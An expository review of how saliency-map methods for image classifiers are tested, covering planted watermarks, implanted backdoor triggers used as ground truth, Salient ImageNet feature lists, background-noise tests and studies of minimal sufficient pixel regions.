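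Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 had an accuracy above 95%. For networks this accurate, nearly all the saliency should fall in the reference region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for an even map. SHAP was better at finding watermarks in larger type, although people need the most help with inconspicuous ones. Watermarks that were present were often easier to find than missing ones. LIME, for instance, can grey out a watermark but can't add one.

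The researchers then raised $r$, so that the birds themselves became informative and the network could use both the bird and the cue. The correct division of credit now depends on a definition, and they used the Shapley value, the rule from game theory on which SHAP is based. It averages two quantities: the accuracy that the cue adds by itself, and the accuracy that it adds once the bird is available. For a nearly perfect network, the cue raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 by itself, and from at most $r$ to 1 when added to the bird. Dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the cue's share:

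$$\frac{\tfrac12\left[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\right]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

This is a minimum, because the network's accuracy from the bird alone may be lower than $r$. At $r=0.8$, for example, at least 70% of the credit belongs to the cue. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, but its saliency on the cue clearly fell as $r$ rose only when the cue was a watermark.

Demanding nearly 100% at $r=0.5$ is somewhat too strict. High accuracy proves that the cue decides the label, but the rest of the picture can still affect the logit. If a watermark adds 10 to the logit and the bird can add 3, the network never makes a mistake, yet a faithful map of the logit may give the bird 3/13 of the saliency, or 23%. The 69% average is therefore less damaging than it seems. The differences between cues are better evidence of a fault, because the networks had to use all five to predict the labels.

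### Triggers implanted in an ImageNet network

The bird networks had only two classes. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) used an ImageNet network with implanted triggers, also known as trojans or backdoors. Implanting a trigger means adding a small patch to some of the training images and labeling them all with a chosen class, so that the network learns to predict that class whenever the patch appears. The team put these patches on 100 photographs of other classes and tested 16 saliency methods on them. They scored each method by the average absolute difference between its map, which had values from −1 to 1, and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

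They compared the methods with two baselines that don't use the network, one of which was an edge detector. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector can produce pictures that look strikingly similar to some saliency maps and highlight features that appear relevant to the class. A method that can't beat the edge detector therefore hasn't been shown to reveal anything about the network. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did only slightly better than the edge detector on average.

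The other baseline was a blank map with 0 everywhere, and only occlusion consistently beat that too. This sounds worse than it is. Let the trigger have $T$ pixels, and let $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ be the total saliency on and off the trigger for a map without negative scores. The blank map's total error is $T$. The saliency map's total error is

$$(T - S_{\text{in}}) + S_{\text{out}}$$

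which is smaller than $T$ only if $S_{\text{in}} > S_{\text{out}}$. More than half the saliency must therefore lie on the trigger, the same threshold that Kim and colleagues use for their synthetic images. If the trigger covers 2% of the photograph, its pixels must be on average more than 49 times as bright as the others. A person could spot the patch on a much less concentrated map. Yet a map that marks one pixel of the trigger and nothing else also beats the blank map, so the baseline can be both too strict and too lenient. For maps that lose to the blank one, making the whole map dimmer reduces the error, which also complicates the comparison with the edge detector.

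Occlusion may have succeeded partly because the triggers were small patches, which suit a method that hides one small patch at a time. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly for very small features, large features, and sets of features that act together.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), a later benchmark with implanted triggers, had better results. It covers nine methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs, and some of its triggers are too faint for people to see. Gradient-based methods and those related to Integrated Gradients excelled at finding these invisible triggers. The two benchmarks used different triggers and different scores, so their results don't contradict each other. In the later one, the researchers restored the pixels that a map had marked, then measured how far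 the score for the trigger's class fell and the score for the true class recovered. They had to leave ImageNet out of the part of the test that used triggers tailored to each image, because those triggers were so weak on large pictures that even random maps could undo them.

### Prominent cues and useful cues

Watermarks and patches stand out from the photographs around them, so a method might highlight them simply because they are conspicuous. This doubt applies to one of the best-known successes of LRP. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues published LRP maps that highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark turned out to be a clue to the class.

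Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a map still highlights a watermark that is no clue at all. They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained networks in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed place. In the second, half of each did. In the third, no picture had one. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability (here in per cent) that the network ranks a random dog above a random cat as more likely to be a dog:

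| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that networks in the first setting used the watermark as a clue, since they did much worse when it no longer separated dogs from cats. The second row shows no such effect.

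The saliency maps hardly reflected this difference. The team divided the average saliency in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture, for two variants of LRP, Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP, and DeConvNet. The ratio was around 2 when a test picture had the watermark and around 1 when it didn't, however the network had been trained to treat it. For the networks from the first two settings, the presence of the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, while the training setting explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector produced a similar pattern.

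A further experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but SHAP and one variant of LRP now assigned less saliency to watermarked areas than to the same areas without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, this is the black ball problem again, because bright watermarks now have values close to zero.

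The team found a similar effect with the lightness of whole photographs. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles, some of them on darkened animal photographs and brightened vehicle photographs, and measured how much saliency each method assigned to lightness rather than hue or saturation. Every method except DeConvNet assigned more saliency to lightness in brighter test photographs, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

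Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to visually prominent structure and only slightly to what a network has learned. The first two settings are strong evidence for this, because their networks treated the watermark so differently. The third setting is less clear. The watermark received the most saliency in these networks, which had never seen one before, but a network can rely on a feature that doesn't help it with the task. Adding watermarks made these networks perform worse, most of all when the watermarks were mainly on dogs (last row of the table). This suggests that the unfamiliar watermark pushed the networks towards "cat". If so, their output did depend on it, and a faithful map should highlight it.

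Even a network from the second setting may need the watermark's pixels. Where the watermark overlaps an animal, the network may have to subtract the watermark's effect to recover the animal's features. Clark and colleagues call this suppression and count saliency on such pixels as uninformative because the pixels alone don't predict the class. But that saliency can be correct for someone who wants to know what the network computes. Measuring how much the watermark changes each network's logits would separate the two cases.

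### Planted cues and the features networks learn unaided

A planted cue is usually a single feature in one place, looks much the same in every picture, and is strong enough to decide the label. The features a network learns from ordinary photographs may be faint, spread across an animal's coat, and partly redundant, so the network can still classify the image correctly without one of them. SHAP scored better with larger watermarks, which suggests that a method's score can depend on how conspicuous the designer made the cue, so a method that finds a bright patch may still miss a subtle difference in fur.

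Planted cues may not always be easier, though. Zhou and colleagues point out that features that seem obvious to people may not be obvious to a network, so they rely on the labels to force the network to use them. A cue can also be hard for one method and easy for another, as the triggers were for LIME and occlusion. Zhou and colleagues suggest using image-generating models to plant more realistic features in future tests. They recommend that engineers who want to explain a network now first train a similar network that must use a known feature, then check whether the chosen saliency method finds it.

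Planting a known feature would help most when the engineer can guess what kind of feature the network might use. Someone worried that a network relies on hospital watermarks in X-rays can plant a watermark. An engineer testing a network that separates two breeds of mountain dog would first need some idea of which differences the network might use.

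## Which features define a class among a thousand

The features that distinguish a Bernese Mountain Dog from a sports car are little help in distinguishing it from a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, which is why the mosaics of the two breeds were so hard to interpret. Every ImageNet class has 999 alternatives, and a feature's importance depends on which of them are plausible for the image. A tester must therefore specify the alternatives before judging whether a saliency map has found the defining features of a class.

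### Fur and a blaze

Take a network with three classes. A and B are dog breeds with the same fur, but only A has a blaze, a white stripe down the face. C is a sports car. Each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the logits are

$$S_A = 2\,\text{fur} + \text{blaze},\qquad S_B = 2\,\text{fur},\qquad S_C = 0$$

Now suppose that a photograph shows both features, and that the network has to choose between A and only one other class:

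| Photograph | Probability of A against C | Probability of A against B | Logit of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features present | 0.95 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Fur removed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Blaze removed | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2 |

All three columns correctly describe the same network. The fur matters more than the blaze for distinguishing A from the sports car, but it makes no difference for distinguishing A from the other breed, where the network performs at chance without the blaze. The logit of A doesn't depend on the alternative, so a map of the logit always attributes twice as much to the fur as to the blaze.

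If the network chooses among all three classes at once, removing the fur lowers the probability of A from 0.71 to 0.58, and removing the blaze lowers it to 0.47, so the blaze matters more. Adding two more classes with a logit of 0, say a fire engine and a snorkel, reverses the order. The probability then falls from 0.66 to 0.405 without the fur and to 0.416 without the blaze. Nothing about the two breeds has changed, but the network has more classes to rule out, and it uses the fur to do so.

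For small changes, the general rule is

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient of the logit. The second subtracts the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by class probability. If only A and B have appreciable probability, the average gradient for the fur is 2, because it is 2 for both classes, so the difference is zero.

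A tester who scores maps against one annotation mask per photograph has therefore chosen one of these questions, usually without stating which.

### Maps for the first and second guess

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether saliency maps differ between a network's two most probable classes, which might be two breeds of dog. They used ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each photograph, they made a map for each of the two classes, took the most salient 5% of pixels in each map, and measured how many of these pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. They tested Grad-CAM, four related methods and a new method of their own, also called CASE.

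| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Which methods passed on DenseNet depended on the layer the team used to make the maps. When they switched from the last convolutional layer to the normalization layer after it, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed.

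A faithful map can fail the test. In the example, the fur contributes most to the logits of both breeds, so two faithful maps of those logits would mark mostly the same pixels. Two breeds may also differ in the colour of the same patch of coat, and then the maps should overlap even if they explain the difference between the breeds. The test shows that users often can't tell from these maps why the network preferred its first choice to its second.

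CASE is designed to answer that question. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class, and averages the gradients of their logits with respect to the features on a late layer. It then removes from the target's gradient $g$ whatever lies in the direction of this average $\bar g$:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g\cdot\bar g}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

In the example, the gradient for A is (2, 1), with the fur first and the blaze second. If B is the only rival, $\bar g$ is (2, 0) and CASE returns (0, 1), which keeps only the blaze. That is correct here, but the formula can remove too much. If the logit of B were equal to the fur instead of twice the fur, CASE would still return (0, 1), even though the fur would now help to separate the breeds. Removing either feature would then lower the probability of A against B from 0.88 to 0.73.

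Williamson and colleagues also hid the most salient 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet, CASE did not differ significantly from any other method. On VGG-19, the average fall was 0.132 for CASE, against 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, and both differences were significant. The researchers suggest that hiding features a class shares with others can reduce confidence more than hiding its distinctive features. Hiding the fur, for example, has this effect when the alternative is a sports car. A perturbation test that measures only the fall in one class's probability can therefore penalise a method for highlighting what distinguishes that class from similar ones.

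### Why husky, and why not shih-tzu

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that testers should state the question a saliency map is meant to answer before they score it. "Why husky?" concerns one class, "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" compares two, and "Why dog?" concerns a group of classes. Fur texture may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. To form the groups, the researchers used WordNet, a database of English words that places "sports car" and "limousine" under "car".

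They propose a separate score for each of four types of question. For the comparison of two classes, $A$ is the network's first choice and $B$ is the most probable other class in the same group. The tester makes a map of what favours $B$ over $A$, blacks out the most salient share $\alpha$ of the pixels to get the image $x_\alpha$, and averages the lead of $A$ as $\alpha$ rises from 10% to 90%:

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

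Here $f$ is a probability, and AUC is the area under the curve. A high score means that $A$ stays much more probable than $B$ as pixels are removed. This can happen because the removed pixels were evidence for $B$ or because the first ones removed were irrelevant to both classes, so a high score is only weak evidence that the map highlights the evidence for $B$.

The methods ranked somewhat differently on ordinary deletion and on the comparison of two classes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did better than SHAP on deletion (18.5 against 20.3, lower is better), but SHAP did better on the comparison (15.9 against 13.5, higher is better). Grad-CAM and Score-CAM also changed places, by smaller margins. Some of this may come from the methods themselves, because the team had to adapt them to compare two classes. IIA, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers, scored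 best on both tests. Three members of the team had helped to develop it.

Elisha and colleagues also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because every method scored higher on the questions about groups. But the four scores average different combinations of probabilities, so their sizes are not comparable.

### A list of five features per class

Even with a fixed question, a tester needs to know which features to look for. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, made the most systematic attempt to list them. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it often appears with the object but is not part of it, like fingers in pictures of plasters.

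They began with a ResNet-50 that had learned from images with small alterations designed to mislead it. This is known as adversarial training, and earlier work had found that networks trained this way tend to compute features that people can recognise. The second-to-last layer of the network produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight for each class and adds up the results. For class $c$ and feature $j$, Singla and Feizi defined importance as

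$$\mathrm{IV}_{c,j} = \bar r_j(c)\,w_{c,j}$$

where $w_{c,j}$ is the weight and $\bar r_j(c)$ is the feature's average value over the training images that the network assigned to the class.

Salient ImageNet covers the five most important features for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 pairs of class and feature. For each pair, five online workers saw the five photographs with the highest value of the feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs altered to amplify it. They judged whether the feature was part of the main object, which made it core, or part of another object or the background, which made it spurious. By majority vote, 1,000 features were core and 160 were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature.

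These features are important to the logit because the formula ignores every other class. By the same rule, the fur would rank first for breed A and the blaze second. A feature that all dogs share could rank first for every breed without distinguishing one from another.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the list to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 features to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. One feature, which seems to respond to mountains, was core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes but spurious for skis, marmots and alpine ibexes. The network computes this feature the same way for all six classes, so whether it is core depends on what people mean by the class name.

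### Adding noise to the listed features

Singla and Feizi tested whether other networks use these features by turning the heatmaps into masks and adding random noise to the regions they covered. The noise was weak enough that a person could still recognise the picture. Without noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drakes correctly. Noise on any region that workers had called spurious, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature.

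Averaged over classes, noise on core and spurious regions did similar damage to four standard networks. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks didn't distinguish between the two kinds of region. But Singla and colleagues later pointed out that the two averages came from different sets of images, and that a spurious mask could cover much of the object. They replaced the spurious masks with everything outside an enlarged core mask, used the same images for both tests, and calculated

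$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_{\text{out}} - a_{\text{in}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

where $a_{\text{out}}$ is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, $a_{\text{in}}$ is the accuracy with noise inside it, and $\bar a$ is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, which allows a fairer comparison between networks that tolerate noise well and networks that don't. The score averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, across 42 models in total. A positive score means that noise on the core region did more damage, so the earlier result probably owed a good deal to the masks.

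*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, introduced the RIVAL10 dataset in 2022. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, merged in pairs into ten broad ones such as "dog", "ship" and "truck". Workers drew masks around the object and each of 18 attributes, including beaks, wheels and floppy ears. A linear classifier given only the list of attributes present in each picture chose the right class 93.3% of the time. The attributes that people name are therefore nearly enough to separate ten broad classes, but they would be much less useful for separating two breeds that both have floppy ears.

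The team added noise of seven strengths to the object or the background and computed the same kind of score as above, with the object's outline as the mask. Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object, but how much more varied widely between types of network. However, the average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the object outlines was similar for all of them. If the noise test correctly measures how much the networks use the background, Grad-CAM missed those differences. The noise test could also be partly wrong, since a network may cope well with noise on a region that it relies on. Both measures depended heavily on the class. Grad-CAM often marked water in pictures of ships and branches in pictures of birds, and ships and birds were two of the classes in which background noise did relatively more damage.

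They also found that adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of all, so these networks were relatively more sensitive to the background than ordinary ResNets. Singla and colleagues found the same tendency, with a drop from 0.44 to 0.38. Salient ImageNet took its features from a network of this type, so that network's five most important features for a class may differ from an ordinary ResNet's.

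### Fifteen classes without a core feature

For 15 ImageNet classes, workers had judged all five features to be spurious. In 2022, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, in *Hard ImageNet*, collected human outlines of the objects in these classes, which include skis, snorkels, hockey pucks, seat belts and the space bar of a keyboard. They then removed the objects in three ways: by painting the object grey, by painting a whole box around it grey, and by covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. These are the accuracies of two networks whose last layer they had retrained to choose among the 15 classes:

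| Test images | ResNet-50 | DeiT, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Object painted grey | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Box painted grey | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Box covered with a neighbouring piece | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Guessing would give 6.7% accuracy. The grey object keeps its outline, which may help the network, but accuracy is still high with the two boxes, which don't show the outline.

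With only 15 classes, however, the background is unusually informative, since snow is enough to tell skis from snorkels and space bars. The original DeiT is a better test because it had to choose among all 1,000 classes. After each kind of removal, it still gave the original label to more than half of the pictures, several times the rate for the 20 classes in RIVAL10. The surroundings of these 15 classes are therefore often enough to identify them, even among 1,000.

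Grad-CAM maps overlapped less with the objects in Hard ImageNet, which are smaller, than with those in RIVAL10. For the retrained ResNet-50, the IoU was only 18.4%. As with the baseball bat, the low overlap is no evidence against Grad-CAM, because the removal tests show that the network can often classify the image without the object.

Moayeri and colleagues also tried two ways of making the networks rely less on the background. The first added noise to the background during training and penalised large gradients there. It raised ResNet-50's IoU from 18.4% to 20.4% but hardly changed its accuracy with the object painted grey, which was 76.2%. The second retrained the last layer on equal numbers of pictures with strong and weak background clues. It lowered the accuracy with the object painted grey to 73.5%, as intended, but left the IoU at 18.4%. The first method therefore looks better by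 IoU and the second by grey-object accuracy, but the changes are too small to support a strong preference for either.

### Photographs with more than one right label

ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even when several would fit. A picture of ice cream on a plate could be labeled "ice cream" or "plate", and Singla and Feizi found that the two classes share a feature that responds to food. If food raises the "ice cream" logit more than the "plate" logit, a scoop of ice cream could count as evidence for "plate" in a map of that class's logit but as evidence against it in a map of its probability.

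In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) chose 100 photographs from each of three ImageNet classes. They discarded photographs that were mislabelled, showed another subject more prominently, or were ambiguous, such as one of a Chihuahua next to a feather boa, which is also an ImageNet class. This is sensible for studying how a network recognises Chihuahuas, but results from selected pictures may not hold for the whole collection.

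If a picture of a wolf is wrongly labeled "husky" and the tester asks for a map of "husky", there is no correct object to outline. Asking for a map of the predicted class avoids this, but then the mask must also belong to that class.

Some ImageNet classes overlap in meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If two classes share all their visible features, no feature distinguishes them, and the difference between their ideal logits is zero. A network that still separates them better than chance must be using some accident of how people collected or labelled the photographs. A faithful saliency map of the logit difference would mark that accident, which no annotator would think to outline. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoided this problem by merging the bird species with identical silhouettes.

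### Lists that come from heatmaps

It is tempting to use the masks in Salient ImageNet as a ground truth for saliency methods, since they cover features rather than whole objects. The trouble is that the masks are themselves heatmaps. Let $A_j(p)$ be the value of feature $j$ in cell $p$ of the last grid in the ResNet-50. The network averages these values over the grid to get $r_j$, then multiplies by the weights $w_{c,j}$ to get the logit. The gradient of the logit is the same in every cell and proportional to $w_{c,j}$, so the Grad-CAM map for this network is

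$$G_c(p) \propto \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j w_{c,j}A_j(p)\Big)$$

The masks are rescaled copies of $A_j$ for the five features with the largest average contributions to the logit. Scoring Grad-CAM on this network against these masks would mean comparing a sum with what are usually its largest terms. This would give Grad-CAM an advantage over pixel-level methods, whether or not it was more faithful.

Using another network makes the comparison less circular, but the masks then describe that network's features instead of those of the network being studied. The workers' answers don't provide an independent check either, because the workers were instructed to judge by the heatmaps and to turn to the amplified pictures only when the heatmaps were unclear. In the reasons they gave, "highlighted" appeared more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. In a second study, a majority of workers agreed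 for 152 of the 160 spurious features that the heatmaps marked the same thing in strongly and weakly activating pictures. This shows that the heatmaps are consistent, but not that a network relies on what they mark.

The noise tests avoid the circularity because they measure how a change to the image affects the network's output. The heatmap marks the water as important, and the fall in accuracy on drakes when noise is added there confirms that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends on that region. If the heatmap had marked an irrelevant region, the noise should have had little effect. Heatmaps can therefore supply candidate features, provided that the final selection is based on other evidence.

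Hinns and Martens produce a list without this last step. They asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class, edited the answers, used another program to find the parts in the photographs, and ranked the parts by average saliency per pixel. For the Chihuahua, the eyes ranked first, followed by the nose and the ears, a ranking the researchers consider logical. For the zebra, the ears ranked first and the stripes only eighth.

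The zebra's stripes may rank low because the network, a VGG16, recognises zebras mainly by other features. The ranking method could also be responsible. It counts a part as last in any picture where the program fails to find it, and averaging saliency per pixel can favour a small part, such as an eye, over a large patch of stripes with more saliency in total. The saliency method could also be wrong. Painting over the stripes and running the network again would help to decide between these explanations. The Chihuahua's eyes need the same test, even though that result is unsurprising.

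### What people mean by "core"

When workers call a feature core, they are describing the object. In the first version of their study, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then classified a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable as one. The researchers kept the same photographs and network but changed the definition to "not part of the object", and limbs then counted as core.

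The judgement still helps an engineer who wants to know whether a network will work in new settings. A drake always has a head but isn't always on a pond, so a network that relies on the pond is likely to fail when the drake is on dry land. But relying on a spurious feature isn't always a mistake. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match, whose flame can be bright enough to hide the matchstick. The flame isn't part of the matchstick by their definition, but it is good evidence that one is there.

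The space bar class shows how this judgement depends on the alternatives. Workers count the other keys as spurious because they are not part of a space bar. Those keys separate a space bar very well from a snorkel, but not from a computer keyboard, which is also an ImageNet class. A network may need the keys to rule out most other classes and the long bar to rule out the keyboard. A map that marks only the keys could therefore be faithful to the "space bar" logit and still omit the feature that distinguishes a space bar from a keyboard.

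## Whether classifiers rely on the whole object or on part of it

A network that ignores the background may still use only part of the object. Suppose a gazelle covers 5,000 pixels of a photograph and an annotator has outlined the whole animal, but the network recognises it from the 1,000 pixels of its head. One saliency map marks exactly the head. Another marks the whole animal evenly, as a program that finds the main object would do without using the network.

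| Score | Map of the head | Map of the whole gazelle |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the head removed by deleting the 1,000 most salient pixels | 100% | 20% on average |

IoU and cosine similarity give the faithful map a lower score because it leaves out the body. The pointing game and relevance mass accuracy measure only whether the saliency lies inside the outline, so they give both maps the same score. Deletion gives the faithful map a better score, because the other map ranks all 5,000 pixels equally and most of the first 1,000 deletions miss the head.

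This would be a minor problem if networks usually used the whole object. The evidence suggests that part of an object is often enough to classify it, but it is harder to show that the network uses only that part.

### Classifying from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that can't relate distant parts of an object to each other. A BagNet computes the evidence for each of the 1,000 classes separately in each small square patch of an image, then averages that evidence over all the patches to get the logits. The arrangement of the patches makes no difference, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

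With patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the image, the network's five most probable classes included the correct one for 87.6% of the test photographs. With 17-pixel patches, this fell to 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without recognising an object's overall shape.

A BagNet still adds up evidence from the whole image, and every patch of the gazelle may contribute. In ten randomly chosen photographs, most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects or on telling details, such as an animal's eyes and legs. But for some classes, the most informative patches are not what an annotator would outline. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it, and a groom by the place where the suit meets the neck.

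Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks add up local evidence in the same way. If they do, hiding several distant patches together should lower the logit by the sum of the separate falls:

$$S_c(x)-S_c\big(x^{(1,\dots,n)}\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[S_c(x)-S_c\big(x^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the image with patch $i$ hidden, and $x^{(1,\dots,n)}$ is the image with all $n$ patches hidden. The equation holds exactly for a BagNet if the patches are far enough apart. Brendel and Bethge replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and correlated the two sides of the equation. For VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so a BagNet is a poorer model of those networks.

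### Predictions that survive on a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction. They started with complete ImageNet photographs and repeatedly filled in the pixels that seemed to matter least, using the average colour. Inception v3, an older convolutional network, needed an average of only 9% of the pixels to give its predicted class a probability of at least 90%. Many of these pixels were outside the object, such as the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, or the sky for a traffic light.

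Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the location of the pixels they found may depend partly on the search method. On ImageNet, they used a fast, gradient-based search, which favoured pixels near the borders. It also favoured the borders on the small images of CIFAR-10, where it found different sets of pixels from their original, slower search. Both searches found pixels that were sufficient for the classification, so neither can show which pixels the network uses in the complete image.

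The pixel sets also rarely worked for other networks. One ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures from the 5% of pixels chosen for it. A second ResNet-18, trained separately, correctly classified only 25.8% from the same pixels. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that different networks rely on different patterns. Alternatively, the search may find pixels that one network happens to respond to when the rest of the picture is missing.

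In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) used a CIFAR-10 picture that a network correctly classified as a bird with a probability of at least 0.99, while giving "frog" at most 0.00001. They then searched for pixels in the picture that would support "frog". In an insertion test on a grey background, these pixels gave "frog" an average probability of 0.71. The positions of the grey pixels can act as evidence, so a fragment that produces a label doesn't prove that the network used that fragment in the original image. Gupta and colleagues therefore want a method's map for a probable label to preserve that label, and its map for an improbable label not to make that label probable.

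Carter and colleagues have evidence that their sparse pictures contain information about the class. An Inception v3 trained and tested only on the 10% of pixels they had selected was 71.4% accurate, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full photographs. However, the original network's predictions had guided the selection, so the new network could have picked up those predictions from the pattern of missing pixels. Rong and colleagues identified the same problem in ROAR.

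In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) tested 15 newer networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using weights available in February 2024. Their program, ReX, divides a photograph into four regions, hides different combinations of them, and subdivides the regions that preserve the prediction. It repeats this from different starting divisions to rank the pixels, then adds pixels to a blank image in that order until the original class is again the most probable.

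| Type of network (three of each) | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% |
| EVA, a large vision transformer | 5–7% |
| ViT, the standard vision transformer | 10–16% |
| ResNet-152 | 13–14% |
| Inception | 23–25% |

The networks also used different parts of the same image. In a photograph of a seashell, one ResNet-152 and an Inception network used no pixels in common.

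The sizes are only a rough guide to how much of an object a network uses. Inception v3 needed 24% of the image here but only 9% in Carter and colleagues' study, even though that study had the stricter requirement of 90% probability. The choice of photographs may explain some of this gap, but the search method probably matters too. An exact search for the smallest set would take far too long, so both programs approximate it, and each result is at best an upper limit. Kelly and colleagues also suggest that a small set indicates that the network copes well with masked images. ConvNeXt-V2 may therefore need fewer pixels than Inception because the blank background affects its predictions less, even if it uses just as much of the object in an ordinary photograph.

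*What Pixels Are Enough?* (July 2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that searches directly for a small sufficient region. SEAMS gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how much of it to keep, and replaces the rest with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a strongly distorted copy of the photograph. It adjusts the values to preserve the network's output with as few pixels as possible. When only the 10% of pixels that SEAMS ranked highest were kept and ROAD's fill replaced the others, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 gave the class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method.

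In a smaller test on ten photographs, SEAMS preserved a class probability of 0.96 with about 1.5% of the image. The blurred background was still visible, and blurred grass and sky can help indicate the class, so the paper describes the preserved pixels as sufficient only together with that background.

The SEAMS masks also depended on the type of network. For the small transformer ViT-S/16, the class-probability masks from searches with different random starting points had an average IoU of 0.62. The masks for ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny had an IoU of only 0.13, although both sets did about equally well on insertion and deletion. A single annotation mask therefore could not match the SEAMS masks for both networks.

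These newer studies use better search methods, but Kelly and colleagues tested no network newer than early 2024, and ViT-B/16 is even older. The results show that small sufficient regions also exist in modern types of network, but they don't establish that these regions are equally small in the latest models.

### When either the head or the body is enough

Some networks may recognise a gazelle from either its head or its body alone. Hiding one part then leaves the prediction unchanged, and we have to hide both to change it. Each part is sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary. In a network that needs both parts, hiding either one changes the prediction, and only the two together are sufficient.

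In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) distinguished the smallest region that allows a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In their example, a photograph of seals, part of one seal's face with its whiskers was enough for the network to be over 90% confident. They had to remove a much larger region to destroy the prediction.

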